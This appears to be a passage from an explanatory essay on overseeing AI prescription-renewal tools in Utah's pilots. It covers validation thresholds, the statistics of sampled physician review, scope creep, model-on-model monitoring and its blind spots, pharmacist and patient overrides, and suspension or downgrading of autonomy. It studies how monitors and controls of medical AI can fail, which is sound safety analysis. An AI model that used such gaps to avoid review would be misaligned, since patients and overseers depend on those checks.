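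Before each reduction in oversight, the Nolla app's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The app must also never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not have the drug and needs a physician.

The second condition is less strict than it sounds, because there may be few patients who should be refused the drugs. If there were only five among the first 100 and the app stopped all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run. The state could test the app better by adding invented patients who should not receive the drugs. The small numbers are easier to accept for acne creams because the risk is low, but the same test would be inadequate for a blood thinner.

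### What could replace case-by-case review

Reviewing a sample takes far less time than reviewing everything, but it protects few individual patients. Suppose software issues 1,000 renewals a month, five of them harmful, and physicians check a random 10%. In about six months out of ten, the sample will contain none of the harmful renewals. If a faulty update raises the number of harmful renewals to 50 a month, the sample will almost certainly include at least one. Sampling can therefore show that a system has become much worse, if reviewers recognise the errors, but about nine in ten harmful renewals still go unchecked.

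Limits on scope prevent some errors. Doctronic left out injectable drugs as a precaution, and its agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician. These limits also exclude some patients, such as people with diabetes who take injections. Companies have a reason to widen the limits once a system is in use. Doctronic hopes to add drugs and says it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* relays Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. A new review for each added group of drugs would reduce that risk but delay access.

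Automatic monitors can examine every output at any hour. Wu and colleagues had models review one another's medical recommendations and found that this could reduce potential harm, but only with a strong model as the final reviewer. Combinations of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, probably because the different models made different mistakes. However, a monitor that reads the same record as the model it checks cannot detect a fact that nobody recorded, and it cannot take responsibility for a decision. If it refers too many sound outputs to doctors, it recreates alert fatigue.

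Patients and pharmacists can catch some of what these methods miss. In Utah, AI renewals carry a label, pharmacists can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. This resembles the override that Brown and Yamoah want. But these safeguards depend on someone suspecting a problem, and a patient who feels well may not know that a blood test is overdue.

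The power to suspend a tool limits how long a fault can continue. Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company must send monthly reports that include complaints and any harm it knows of. But suspension comes after at least some patients have been exposed, and monthly reports are a slow way to learn of a fault. The state could shorten the delay by setting thresholds in advance and having an independent body collect the data.

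Liu and Liu also propose downgrading a system when the conditions for its safe use are no longer met, for example by returning from A3 to A2 so that a person approves each action again. That would protect patients without stopping the service, but only if enough trained people are still available to approve the actions. A clinic that has used automation to cut its staff may have to choose between running a system that may be unsafe and turning patients away.
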